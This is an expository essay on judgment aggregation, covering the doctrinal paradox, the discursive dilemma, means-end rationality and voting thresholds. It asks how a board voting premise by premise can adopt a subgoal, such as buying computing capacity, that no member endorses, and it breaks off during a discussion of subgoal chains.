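# Can a group be committed to a subgoal that none of its members endorses? Combining separate judgments about ends and means

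## What the question is and the terms it needs

A group that has to act usually needs to settle what it is trying to achieve and what would achieve it. It can answer these questions separately, sometimes in different meetings or through different people, and then do whatever the answers jointly imply. Members who gave one of the answers may not accept what the two imply together. Legal scholars noticed this problem in the 1980s, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since built the field of judgment aggregation around it, studying how a group can combine its members' judgments on connected questions.

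Suppose three directors of a research institute must decide whether to secure a large reserve of computing capacity. They agree that the institute should do so if and only if it aims to finish its vaccine design this year and will not finish in time without the reserve. Director A wants the design finished this year but thinks the existing machines are enough. Director B would rather the institute took longer over the design, but agrees that finishing this year would require the reserve. Director C wants the design finished this year and thinks this requires the reserve.

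| | We aim to finish the vaccine design this year | We will finish only with that reserve | Secure the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

"We aim to finish the vaccine design this year" states an end, which is something a person, group or system aims at for its own sake or takes as given for the decision at hand. "We will finish only with that reserve" is a means-end belief, a belief about what would achieve an end or what the end requires. Both are premises, the judgments from which the directors derive their answer about the purchase. The purchase is a subgoal, since the institute would adopt it only because it serves the end.

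A member endorses the subgoal if they accept it on their own judgment of all the premises. C endorses it, but A and B do not. Either of them might still sign the purchase order on Monday because the board has settled the matter. Signing for that reason does not count as endorsement, though organisations could hardly run if people refused to do it.

### Two ways to take the vote

The board can reach its decision in two ways. Under a premise-based procedure, it votes on each premise separately and adopts whatever follows from the results. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, pictures a chairperson who calls for a show of hands on each premise and then lets the outcome follow logically. The directors accept the end and the means-end belief, each by two to one, and so buy the reserve. Under a conclusion-based procedure, each director works out the answer alone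 and the board votes only on the purchase, which fails by two to one.

Each row of the table is consistent, and the directors agree on how the premises bear on the purchase, so nobody has reasoned badly. The split arises because A and C accept the end, B and C accept the belief, and only C accepts both. Pettit's conditions for the pattern are only that a conclusion depends on several separable premises, that a majority accepts each premise, and that the overlap between those majorities is too small to be a majority itself.

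Under the premise-based procedure, then, the institute buys its reserve even though only one of its three directors, C, endorses the purchase. As long as the directors answer only yes or no, at least one of them must endorse it, because any two majorities of the same three people share a member.

C, the only director who endorses the purchase, can defend it from start to finish and can notice when it stops making sense, for example because the vaccine deadline has slipped. If C rejected it too, nobody would be in that position, and the board would be deciding against what each of its members individually concludes. That is a unanimity violation (economists call it a violation of the Pareto principle), and it is much harder to excuse than overruling a majority. One more premise is enough to produce it. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) shows this with three workers who all reject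 a pay sacrifice even though a majority accepts each reason for it. An unendorsed subgoal is a subgoal that a group adopts although no member endorses it. The question is when groups can end up with one, and what that would amount to.

### From appeal courts to groups in general

Before the pattern had a name, Poisson described a problem of similar structure in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca did so in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. The modern discussion began with appeal courts, where several judges decide a case together. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the law professors Kornhauser and Sager imagined a defendant who appeals a conviction on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. One judge accepts only the confession complaint, another accepts only the jury complaint, and the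 third accepts neither.

Either complaint would be enough to overturn the conviction, and two of the three judges each accept a different one, so a majority thinks the defendant should win. But each complaint fails by two to one, so a court that votes issue by issue upholds the conviction. Kornhauser and Sager found this unfair to the defendant, though they saw some merit in it, since ruling on one issue at a time may make it easier for a court to treat similar cases alike. The court here rejects a conclusion that most of its members accept. In the directors' table, the institute instead adopts a conclusion that most of its members reject.

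The name "doctrinal paradox" came later. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, traces it to a paper that Kornhauser published alone in 1992, and the standard example to joint work from the following year. In that example, a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only the contract, another only the breach, and a third accepts both, so the votes follow the same pattern as in the directors' table. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, concluded that neither way of voting is always better. They proposed that a court facing the paradox hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use, after discussing issues such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more.

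Pettit extended the problem beyond courts and renamed it the discursive dilemma. It is "discursive" because it can arise in any group that makes judgments on the basis of reasons, even without legal doctrine. It is a "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice rather than, strictly, a paradox. The group can follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its positions consistent and risk overriding its members on one question.

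Mongin argues that the change of name hid a change of problem, and the directors' table shows both versions. The doctrinal paradox is a clash between two procedures, where the board buys the reserve under one but not under the other. The discursive dilemma, in the form that Pettit later worked out with Christian List, appears when the board votes on everything and is recorded as having the aim, believing that the aim requires the reserve, and declining to secure the reserve. These positions are inconsistent regardless of which entries are labelled as premises. The older version, the doctrinal paradox, is more useful for asking how a subgoal comes about, because it shows what the group derives from what.

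Pettit's other extension, in which the premises can come up at different times, probably matters more in practice. He imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and has to take a position on other spending in September. A majority may well have backed each promise, and a new majority may now want more spending elsewhere, which would be inconsistent with those promises.

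A group can always revoke an earlier position. But Pettit argues that a group with a purpose cannot do this habitually without becoming a laughing stock, so it will often have to let its past judgments determine its later ones. An institute could arrive at its reserve this way. Suppose the board adopts the vaccine deadline in January and accepts an engineering estimate in April. By June the purchase looks like a formality, and the directors may never have seen their views side by side in a table.

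That argument concerns what holds a group together over time, not whether the group should follow its premises in a given case. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, object to any general rule that it should. They agree that the pattern can arise in any group of three or more whose decision breaks down into at least two parts, but note that for courts the choice of procedure usually does not change the result.

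In one of Kornhauser and Sager's counterexamples, three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro and Lisa wants the ribs, each because she thinks the food is better there. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is around the corner. If the friends first vote on what should count, they choose food quality, and if they then vote on which food is better, they choose the ribs. But two of the three wanted the bistro, and Kornhauser and Sager think it would be bizarre to overrule them this way.

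The example relies on a distinction between preferences and judgments from their 1986 article. Two people can say "I prefer meat" and "I prefer fish" without contradicting each other, but "meat is healthier" and "fish is healthier" can't both be true, so the disagreement gives each speaker a reason to think again. Voting on reasons makes more sense for judgments than for preferences. The directors' case is awkward because it may involve both. Whether the design needs the reserve has a right answer, but "We aim to finish this year" could be either a judgment about what the institute ought to do or just a statement of what the directors want.

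Their other counterexample concerns judgments of fact. Three expert policymakers must decide on drastic cuts in car emissions, which everyone agrees would be right only if dangerous warming is on its way and no new technology will avert it. One expert accepts both claims, as C does in the institute. But somebody who is 70 percent sure of each of two independent claims should be only 49 percent sure that both are true. Kornhauser and Sager point out that the lone supporter may therefore have good reason to oppose the cuts. All three experts then vote against the cuts, even though a majority accepts each premise, as before. So although the two majorities must share a member, that member can accept each premise and still have reason to reject the conclusion, if accepting a claim means judging it more likely than not.

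### Why the example is about computing capacity

Resources are the natural subgoal to worry about because they serve so many different ends. A reserve that would speed up a vaccine design would also speed up a climate model, so directors with quite different plans for the institute can each see a use for it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for so many final goals that agents who want very different things may all have reason to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the idea chiefly to Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, and gives money, energy and compute as examples of all-purpose resources, while allowing that the claim that they help with *any* end requires quite a bit of idealisation. Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*,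 describes being not at all likely to pursue a billion dollars, given the time it would take, even though the money might well help with Gallow's ends. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction with a bank robbery. It would bring in useful money, but Thorstad would not commit it even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of concern for other people and the rule of law. These points are about single agents, who can weigh a plan against its drawbacks and their own scruples. A board that votes premise by premise takes account of a drawback or a scruple only if it comes up as a premise or has already influenced someone's vote on one.

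### The checks, in order

Someone who has to judge whether a particular committee, organisation or multi-agent AI system can end up with an unendorsed subgoal can work through these checks:

1. Write down the end, the means-end belief and the subgoal as separate sentences, and make sure that the subgoal really follows from the other two.
2. If the group votes on its premises, count them and find the threshold, meaning the number or share of members who must accept a proposition before the group accepts it. These show whether the last endorser can disappear.
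3. Find out who decides which premise. Under split authority, where different members or components decide different premises, it may be nobody's job to judge them all.
4. See whether the group averages its members' probabilities and values instead of counting votes.
5. Ask whether the group is really committed to the subgoal, or whether its procedure has only turned out a sentence that sounds like a commitment. Pettit thinks that some groups have minds of their own, and not everyone will want to go that far.
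6. In an AI system, trace the end, the belief and the subgoal to the components that supplied them. A component might be one model instance with its own instructions and context.
7. Choose a safeguard last, once it is clear which of these routes is open, and weigh what it would cost.

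## Stating the end, the means-end belief and the subgoal

The three directors agreed in advance on what would justify securing the reserve, but real boards rarely settle that much. They have a strategy document, an engineer's report and a purchase proposal, and somebody has to turn these into sentences before anyone can check whether the purchase follows from the strategy and the report.

It helps if the sentences are all of one kind. "We aim to finish this year" expresses an intention, "we will finish only with that reserve" expresses a belief, and "secure the reserve" is an instruction, so a yes to each means something different. Dietrich (2007), in *A generalised model of judgment aggregation*, allows groups to vote on beliefs, desires or actions, but warns against mixing them on one agenda. A desire for something can be restated as the judgment that it is desirable. The institute could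 then write "the institute should finish the design this year", "it will not finish this year without the reserve" and "the institute should secure the reserve", and a director could believe or disbelieve each.

"Desirable" is a little weak for the end, which has to be something the board has decided to pursue. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, imagines someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. It isn't irrational to want both, even though one desire will go unmet, but it would be irrational to intend both. Similarly, an institute's strategy may list a dozen desirable things, and the institute doesn't have to take the means to each one.

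### Necessary, sufficient and best means

Means-end beliefs come in different strengths, and a board that has the end gets something different out of each.

| The board believes | What follows if it also holds the end |
|---|---|
| "We will finish only with the reserve" (necessary means) | Secure the reserve or give up the end |
| "With the reserve, we will finish" (sufficient means) | Nothing about the reserve in particular |
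| "The reserve is the best way to finish" (best means) | Secure the reserve, unless its costs or the board's other ends outweigh the advantage |

Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get them there can coherently refuse to fly, perhaps because they think going by sea is cheaper. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), where the clear cases of incoherence all involve means that the person believes to be necessary. As Way points out, a traveller does have to take some sufficient means. So does a board, but nothing so far requires that means to be the reserve.

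The wording of the means-end belief can change the vote. Director A thinks the existing machines are enough and so rejects "we will finish only with the reserve". But A would presumably accept "with the reserve, we will finish", since extra machines would do no harm. If B and C also think the reserve would be enough, the chair can get a unanimous vote for the second sentence. In the minutes, this would look like stronger support than the two-to-one votes in the original table, but the purchase doesn't follow from that sentence.

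A means can be necessary for an end and still be unlikely to achieve it. In Jackson and Pargetter's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only by accepting the invitation. But the professor would very probably accept and then never write the review, so it is doubtful that the professor ought to accept. Some philosophers insist that the professor ought to both accept and write. A board can avoid this dispute by asking how likely the institute is to finish if it has the reserve. If nobody is free to run the simulations, the machines will sit idle even if the design requires them.

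Even a necessary means need not become a subgoal. *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005) limits the requirement to cases where you believe the means will come about only if you intend it. In Broome's example, the Queen has to be awake at six to catch a plane, but she is getting up at five anyway to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six. If a sponsor is about to donate the computing capacity, the institute still needs the reserve, but its board need not adopt it as a subgoal.

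Timing also matters. A new doctoral student need not already intend to submit the final paperwork, and a board that could still buy in September isn't being inconsistent if it declines in June. Declining in June would be inconsistent if the board also accepted that "unless we decide now to secure the reserve, the institute will not finish this year". Few engineering reports make a claim that strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz suggests that occasions for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

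Philosophers agree less about best means. Broome thinks a rational person also intends the means they believe is best for an end they have. Way thinks this is often but not always true, because flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but a slower route could let you visit friends.

The two philosophers may mean different things by "best". If the best means is the fastest or surest one for this particular end, Way is right, because the board has other ends. Renting a university's machines at night might be slower but leave enough money for the climate model. If "best" already accounts for the costs and the other ends, nothing is left to outweigh the best means. But then a yes to "the reserve is the best means" combines several judgments on which the directors may differ, and the table no longer shows those judgments.

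### A missing cost premise

Suppose A reads the engineering report and agrees that the existing machines are inadequate, and B comes to accept the deadline. All three directors now accept both premises. But the reserve would use up the budget of half the institute's other projects, and all three think this is too much. A secretary working only from the minutes would conclude that the board had committed itself to a purchase that every director rejects.

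This looks like an unendorsed subgoal because the agenda left out a premise. Combining the directors' views did not distort them, since each director accepts the two listed premises and rejects the purchase for the same unlisted reason. Once the chair adds "finishing this year is worth what the reserve costs", all three directors reject that premise and the purchase no longer follows. This kind of omission is worth ruling out first, because a better agenda is enough to fix it.

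Whether a drawback of the means counts against the end depends on the means-end belief, because a necessary means has no alternative. In a version of the Alaska example, you ought to take a job there, and the flight costs more than you would earn, but you can also get free passage on a merchant ship. The cost is then a reason against flying, not against taking the job. If flying were the only way to get there, the cost would count against taking the job itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which the only way to improve a college's policy is to kill an old don who blocks every change. One natural response is that this is a strong reason against improving the policy.

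So directors who think the reserve is both necessary and too expensive can't coherently keep intending to finish this year. Their end is something like "finish this year if we can do it within the present budget", and the minutes should have recorded it that way.

### Does holding the end oblige the group to take the means?

Suppose the board has now written everything down, including the costs. It intends the end and believes it will achieve that end only by deciding to secure the reserve. Philosophers disagree about what this requires of the board.

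On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, you must intend the means. On the wide-scope reading, you must only avoid intending the end and believing that the means is necessary while not intending the means. Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain in *Structural Rationality* that only the narrow-scope reading lets you derive a requirement to intend the means from the fact that you intend the end and hold the belief.

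The usual objection to the narrow reading is that it makes obligations too easy to create. If a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival, and if we ought to do what rationality requires, then on this reading the ruler ought to intend the killing. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the ruler has created the obligation just by adopting an end. Broome argues that the mistake is to infer, from a reason to (take the means if you have the end), that once you have the end, you have a reason to take the means. The same inference fails for necessity, since no particular widow had to marry even though it is necessarily true that a widow has been married.

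Raz argues that a reason to avoid the combination would have to be a reason for each way of avoiding it, which would bring the bootstrapping back. Broome replies with a counterexample. You have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the food in front of you or by killing yourself, but you have no reason at all to kill yourself. Broome remains agnostic about whether we always have a reason to be coherent.

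The difference matters in practice if the board can still revise its end. A chair who announces that the January and April votes oblige the directors to buy in June is relying on the narrow reading. On the wide reading, the board may buy the reserve, drop the deadline or reconsider the estimate. If no director endorses the purchase, coherence alone gives the directors no reason to buy the reserve rather than drop the deadline.

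The chair's "We have to buy it" can also be understood in a harmless way. Finlay, as Way reports, suggests that "if you intend the end, you ought to take the means" can mean roughly that you won't achieve the end otherwise. The chair's statement is often true in that sense, but directors may mistake it for a decision already made.

Kolodny and others object to the wide reading because the ways out of the forbidden combination don't seem equally rational. A director who starts to doubt the engineers only after seeing the bill has escaped the combination, but not for a good reason. According to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, defenders reply that separate rules govern which attitudes you may base on which. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, describes the choice as intending the necessary means or not intending the end. This is a good working rule for a board, because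 a board can change its end by deciding to but should change its estimate only on evidence.

Kolodny also doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kolodny holds that telling people that rationality requires something of them amounts to pointing out what they already think they have reason to do. If a board adopts a purchase that no director wants, it isn't obvious who thinks there is reason to make it.

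This freedom depends on the end being open to revision. Suppose a funder's contract fixes the deadline and nobody can honestly doubt the estimate. Then buying is the only way left to avoid the combination. If we ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what we ought, the obligation to buy returns, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains. Bratman answers that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves, and that it lapses where we can't revise the end. But people who don't know that their end is fixed, and who deliberate carefully about the means, still seem to be governing themselves. A board could be in this position if it hasn't read the grant terms that fix its deadline.

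The board can also lose the choice as time passes. Suppose a rule requires the board either not to have held the end and the belief in April or to intend the purchase in June. By June nobody can change what the board held in April, so the board can satisfy the rule only by intending the purchase. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe this problem for the related requirement to intend what you believe you ought to do. They find more agreement on a rule against abandoning intentions arbitrarily, which is close to Pettit's worry about groups that keep revoking their positions. Under that rule the directors could still reopen the deadline in June, because discovering that none of them wants what it requires is hardly an arbitrary reason.

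### What "if" means in a means-end belief

"We will finish only with the reserve" means that if the institute goes without the reserve, it will not finish this year. Classical logic treats "if a then b" as a material conditional, which means "a is false or b is true". That reading causes problems when people vote on the if-then statement itself.

*The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications* (Dietrich, 2010) illustrates this with the board of a central bank. Its members vote on whether economic growth will pick up, whether inflation will pick up, and whether inflation will pick up if growth does. A third of the board accepts all three claims, a third accepts only the conditional claim, and a third accepts only that growth will pick up. Majorities therefore accept the growth forecast and the conditional claim but reject the inflation forecast, much as the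 directors accepted both premises and rejected the purchase.

On the material reading, a member who rejects the link must believe that growth will pick up and inflation will not, because only then is "growth will not pick up or inflation will" false. But someone who thinks that growth wouldn't bring inflation may have any view about whether either will happen. The material reading also makes silly claims true, such as "If the sun stops shining, then we burn", which is true simply because the sun doesn't stop shining.

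Dietrich therefore reads the link subjunctively, using a logic that goes back to Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this reading, "if a then b" means that b would be true if a were. Its truth depends on whether b holds in situations that are similar to the actual one and in which a holds. Accepting the link still rules out accepting a and rejecting b, but rejecting the link leaves open whether to accept or reject a and b. Because these constraints are weaker, Dietrich can prove that suitable voting thresholds keep such a group consistent.

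The institute has the same problem. Suppose A thinks the existing machines are enough but expects the design to be late anyway, because two of the modellers have resigned. On the material reading, A contradicts themself, because rejecting the link means predicting that the institute will finish on time without the reserve. B, who would rather take longer, might expect the institute to miss the date whatever it buys. On the same reading, B would then have to accept the link, even with no view about the machines. The chair can avoid both results by asking, "If we went without the reserve, would that stop us from finishing this year?"

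### From what causes the end to what justifies the means

A link of this kind can be causal or justificational, and Dietrich gives examples of each. The size of the ozone hole might cause global warming to continue, which might cause a species to die out. The link from a wet street to rain is justificational, because the wet street indicates rain without causing it. Justificational links can also support claims about what ought to happen, as when an environmental panel considers whether the size of the ozone hole supports a tax on kerosene.

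The institute needs both a causal link and a justifying one. The link in its means-end belief runs from the reserve to the finished design and is causal, or nearly so. (Philosophers also count preconditions as means, such as registering for a conference, and parts, such as one measure of a sonata.) The step to the subgoal runs the other way, from "we should finish this year" to "we should secure the reserve". It can't be causal, because wanting the design finished doesn't cause the machines to arrive. The end and the causal belief together are supposed to *justify* the purchase.

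Two directors could therefore agree on every causal fact and still disagree about the subgoal. One of them might object to how the supplier treats its workers and deny that a deadline justifies buying from it. Combining the members' causal models is hard, and a board that managed it would know only what was likely to happen with and without the reserve. It would still have to decide whether the difference was a good enough reason to buy.

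### What counts as a member's endorsement

To find out whether anyone endorses the purchase, an investigator could ask each director for an overall answer, work out what each director's votes on the premises imply, or look at who is carrying out the purchase. These methods can give different results.

An investigator who infers support for the purchase from the votes on the premises, which the minutes already contain, can go wrong in both directions. A director may accept both premises and still reject the purchase because of its cost or supplier, or because they are only fairly sure of each premise, like the expert who had reason to vote against the emissions cuts. A director may also reject a premise and want the reserve anyway. B, for example, has no interest in the deadline but might want the machines for a climate model. B would then support the purchase, but not as a means to finishing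 the vaccine design. The investigator should record this support separately, because it would disappear if the institute cancelled the climate project.

Carrying out the purchase is even weaker evidence, because the finance officer who places the order and the outvoted director who defends it to the staff may accept it only in their roles.

The director's overall answer is the best evidence, provided that the director has considered all the premises. A good way to ask is "Taking everything into account, should the institute secure this reserve?", preferably in private and before anyone knows how the votes on the premises have gone. If the answer doesn't fit the director's own premises, the next question is what is missing from the list. Often it will be a cost or a moral concern that the board can add and vote on. A director who can't name anything may not have put the premises together yet,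 and should have the chance to do so before anyone counts that director for or against the purchase.

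## Checking whether a vote on the premises can yield a subgoal nobody endorses

Once a board has written down its premises, it can check whether its way of voting could commit it to the purchase even if no member endorses it. This depends mostly on how many premises there are and how many votes each one needs.

### Two premises and three premises

Suppose a board of n members accepts a premise when more than half of them do. If the board accepts both the end and the means-end belief, each received more than n/2 votes, so together they received more than n. Since there are only n members, at least one must have voted for both. This is why the directors' original table had to include someone like C.

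Counting objections gives the same result and extends more easily to further premises. If a premise passes by a majority, fewer than half of the n members rejected it. Two such premises therefore receive fewer than n objections in total, so at least one member objects to neither. Three premises can receive almost 3n/2 objections, which is usually enough for every member to object to at least one.

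The argument depends on both votes being majorities of the same group of people. Suppose a nine-member board has a quorum of five. In January, three of the five members present vote for the deadline. In April, five members are again present, and three who did not vote for the deadline vote for the engineering estimate. Both motions pass, but nobody has voted for both, so even two premises can produce a purchase that no member endorses. Abstentions can have the same effect. The attendance lists are worth checking before anyone relies on the two majorities overlapping.

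Pettit's example of the three workers, mentioned earlier, shows the effect of a third premise. The workers own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
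|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three workers objects to a different premise, and each objection loses two to one. If they vote on the premises and follow the results, they give up a pay rise that all three wanted to keep.

A vote on the premises can also commit the institute to the purchase when no board member endorses it. Suppose the board adds "the cost is acceptable" as a third premise, and C, who endorsed the purchase in the original table, decides it is too expensive.

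| | We aim to finish this year | We will finish only with the reserve | The cost is acceptable | Secure the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Here the board votes on the cost premise, which was missing in the earlier case. The premise passes because A and B think the institute can afford the machines. The board therefore buys a reserve that no director endorses, even though it left no premise out.

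C's row makes sense only if the vote on the deadline leaves the cost for later, since somebody who thinks that a necessary means costs too much can't keep intending the end. If C already considers the cost when voting on the deadline, C votes No, the deadline fails by two to one, and the institute buys nothing. So the outcome can depend on how one director understands the question.

Journal refereeing has the same structure. In an example from Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), a journal accepts a paper if and only if it is valid, novel and of significant interest. Three referees could each find a different one of these missing and recommend rejection, but an editor who followed the majority on each criterion would have to accept the paper. Nehring admits that real editors usually play a more active role.

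### How many votes each premise needs

A board can avoid adopting a subgoal that no member endorses by requiring more than a simple majority on each premise. Nehring's condition is that if K premises must all hold, each one needs the support of more than 1 − 1/K of the members. This works because a premise that passes has fewer than n/K objectors, so the K premises have fewer than n objections in total, and at least one of the n members objects to none of them.

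| Premises that must all hold | Support each one needs | Votes on a board of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 1/2 | 6 |
| 3 | more than 2/3 | 7 |
| 4 | more than 3/4 | 8 |
| 5 | more than 4/5 | 9 |
| 10 | more than 9/10 | 10 |

Exactly two-thirds is not enough for three premises, as the last directors' table shows. On a board of three, "more than two-thirds" means everybody.

The premises need not all have the same threshold. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) prove a condition for groups that set a separate threshold for each proposition. Whenever k propositions can't all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped, their thresholds must add up to more than n(k − 1), where n is the number of group members. Otherwise the group could accept all k propositions.

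For the purchase, anyone can check this from the board's rules by adding up the largest number of members who can reject each premise without stopping it. If the total is less than the number of board members, at least one member accepts every premise whenever all the premises pass. Otherwise, all the premises can pass without any member accepting every one. With simple majorities, the total for the three directors is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the board can approve the purchase even if no director accepts all three premises. If the cost premise needs unanimity and the other two need only a majority, the total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the board can approve the purchase only if at least one director accepts all three.

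The wording of the agenda also matters. If a board of ten requires seven votes on each of three premises, it can override at most nine objections, so if all three pass, at least one member must have accepted them all. Suppose the secretary then splits the engineering estimate into "the existing machines are too slow" and "nobody will lend us faster ones". With four premises the board can override twelve objections, enough for every member to have rejected at least one premise. The board could then adopt a subgoal that no member endorses, even though the voting rule and the members' views have not changed.

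Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that at least one member accepts every premise. Like the expert on car emissions, that member may still be too unsure that all the premises are true to endorse the purchase.

### When there is more than one route to the end

In the cases so far, every premise had to hold, but often one consideration can stand in for another. Nehring mentions university tenure, where excellent teaching can make up for a narrow research record. An institute that wants more computing capacity might buy or rent machines and not mind which.

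This introduces the opposite unanimity violation, where a group rejects something every member endorses. Suppose any one of three reasons would justify getting more capacity, and each director accepts a different one. All three want the capacity, but each reason fails by two to one, so the group rejects it. Raising the thresholds makes this worse.

Under Nehring's conditions, when all K premises must hold, the shares of support required for the premises must add up to at least K − 1. When any one premise is enough, the shares can add up to no more than 1. With three premises, the total must be at least 2 in the first case and at most 1 in the second, so no single set of thresholds suits both kinds of decision. Nehring considers this a minor problem because a group can choose its thresholds to fit each decision, but a board can't use one two-thirds rule for everything.

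The harder result is about single decisions whose condition falls between "all of these" and "any of these". For example, the institute's policy might be to secure the reserve if at least three of its four projects need it.

| | Vaccine design needs it | Climate model needs it | Genome project needs it | Archive needs it | Secure the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
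| Director B | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each director thinks that only two projects need the reserve, and the policy requires three to buy it. But a majority thinks that the first project needs it, and the same is true of the second and the third, so under the policy the board buys it.

Higher thresholds can keep the group from adopting what everybody rejects, but sometimes only by letting it refuse what everybody endorses. Suppose a decision requires at least L of K criteria, where 1 < L < K. To avoid ever adopting what everybody rejects, the group must set the average share of support required for a criterion to at least 1 − 1/L. To avoid ever refusing what everybody endorses, it must keep that average to at most 1/(K − L + 1). For two criteria out of three, both limits are one half, and majority voting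 just meets both. For three out of four, the average would have to be at least two-thirds and at most one half, which is impossible.

Nehring proves that whenever K is at least 4 there is no way out, even for groups that give some members more weight than others. Any rule that decides the criteria separately, unless it makes one member a dictator, violates unanimity at some profile, meaning some possible combination of the members' judgments. (The proof assumes that gaining a supporter never hurts a criterion and that the group accepts unanimous verdicts on each criterion.)

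The theorem covers violations in either direction, but the two limits are separate, so a board that only wants to avoid unendorsed subgoals needs to meet only one of them. In the four-project case, it could require more than two-thirds support for the claim that a given project needs the reserve. It would then never buy a reserve that all its members oppose, though it would sometimes refuse one that they all endorse.

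Alternative routes to an end produce decisions of this more complex kind because few premises then settle the decision alone. Suppose the institute can buy machines if the supplier can deliver in time and the budget covers the purchase. It can also rent machines if the university has some free at night and the institute's data is allowed to leave the building. None of these four conditions is necessary, since the other route might work, and none is sufficient, since each route requires two.

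With just these two routes, a majority vote on the conditions always gives a result that some director endorses. Nehring shows that this holds for only a few kinds of decision, including this one. If the board accepts both conditions for buying, some director accepts both too. If the board rules out both routes, it has rejected a condition of each, and some director rejects both of those conditions.

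But the directors also have to want the design finished this year, which adds a third premise to each route. If the votes count equally and the board wants to avoid both kinds of violation, Nehring's inequalities then leave only one solution, in which the four practical conditions need simple majorities and the end needs unanimity. Any director can therefore block the end. A third route might be to borrow a partner's machines, if the partner agrees and the software runs on them. With that route added, under Nehring's classification, the board can avoid both kinds of violation only if one person alone decides at least one of the premises.

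These results assume that the premises are logically independent and together settle a single conclusion. *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) drops those assumptions. It requires only that the group decides each premise separately and never overrides its members when they are unanimous. If the premises are linked closely enough by logic, one member's judgments must determine the group's verdict on all of them. If the group may leave some questions open, the alternative is an oligarchy, a fixed set of members whose unanimous agreement decides each premise.

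The plain three-premise purchase escapes this because a high threshold makes a premise harder to accept than to reject. On a board of ten, seven members have to accept the estimate, but four are enough to reject it. If the board used the same standard for acceptance and rejection, and for every premise, Dietrich and Mongin's theorem would apply to the three-premise purchase too. Majority voting on an odd-sized board meets this condition, which is one way to see why it fails here.

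### Chains of subgoals

A group usually adopts more than one subgoal. The reserve needs a building, the building needs money, and each subgoal may seem to follow obviously from the one before.

Dietrich has a theorem for groups that vote on everything, including the subgoals. Call the end a, the subgoal b, and the link between them "if a then b", read subjunctively as before. Write m for the number of votes that each proposition needs. The group is sure to stay consistent if and only if, for every link on its agenda,

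m(b) ≤ m(a) + m(if a then b) − n.

Suppose a board of ten requires eight votes for the end and eight for the link. If both pass, at most two members rejected the end and at most two rejected the link, so at least six accept both. Any consistent member who accepts both also accepts the subgoal, so the subgoal gets at least six votes. That is enough to pass if it needs six or fewer. If it needs seven, exactly six members might support it, and the board would then accept the end and the link while rejecting the subgoal that follows from them.

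The inequality also ensures that at least one member supports the subgoal whenever the end and the link both pass. Its right-hand side is the minimum overlap between the supporters of the end and the supporters of the link. So when both pass under a rule that satisfies the inequality, at least m(b) members accept the subgoal because they accept both premises. Dietrich's thresholds are always at least one vote, so m(b) is never zero. For the original two-premise board of three, the minimum overlap is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the board is safe from contradicting itself only if a single vote is enough to approve the purchase. To guarantee two endorsers, it must require unanimity on the end or on the link.

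In a chain, each subgoal becomes the starting point for the next, and the guaranteed overlap shrinks at every link. Dietrich gives an example with ten people, eight votes needed for every link, and thresholds of 8, 6 and 4 at three successive levels. Carrying the same subtraction two steps further, which Dietrich does not do, gives 2 and then 0. For the institute, the chain might look like this:

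| What the board accepts | Members certain to accept this and every step before it |
|---|---|
| Finish the vaccine design this year | 8 |
| To do that, run the full simulations by autumn | 6 |
| To do that, secure the reserve | 4 |
| To do that, build a hall for the machines | 2 |
| To do that, borrow against the main building | 0 |

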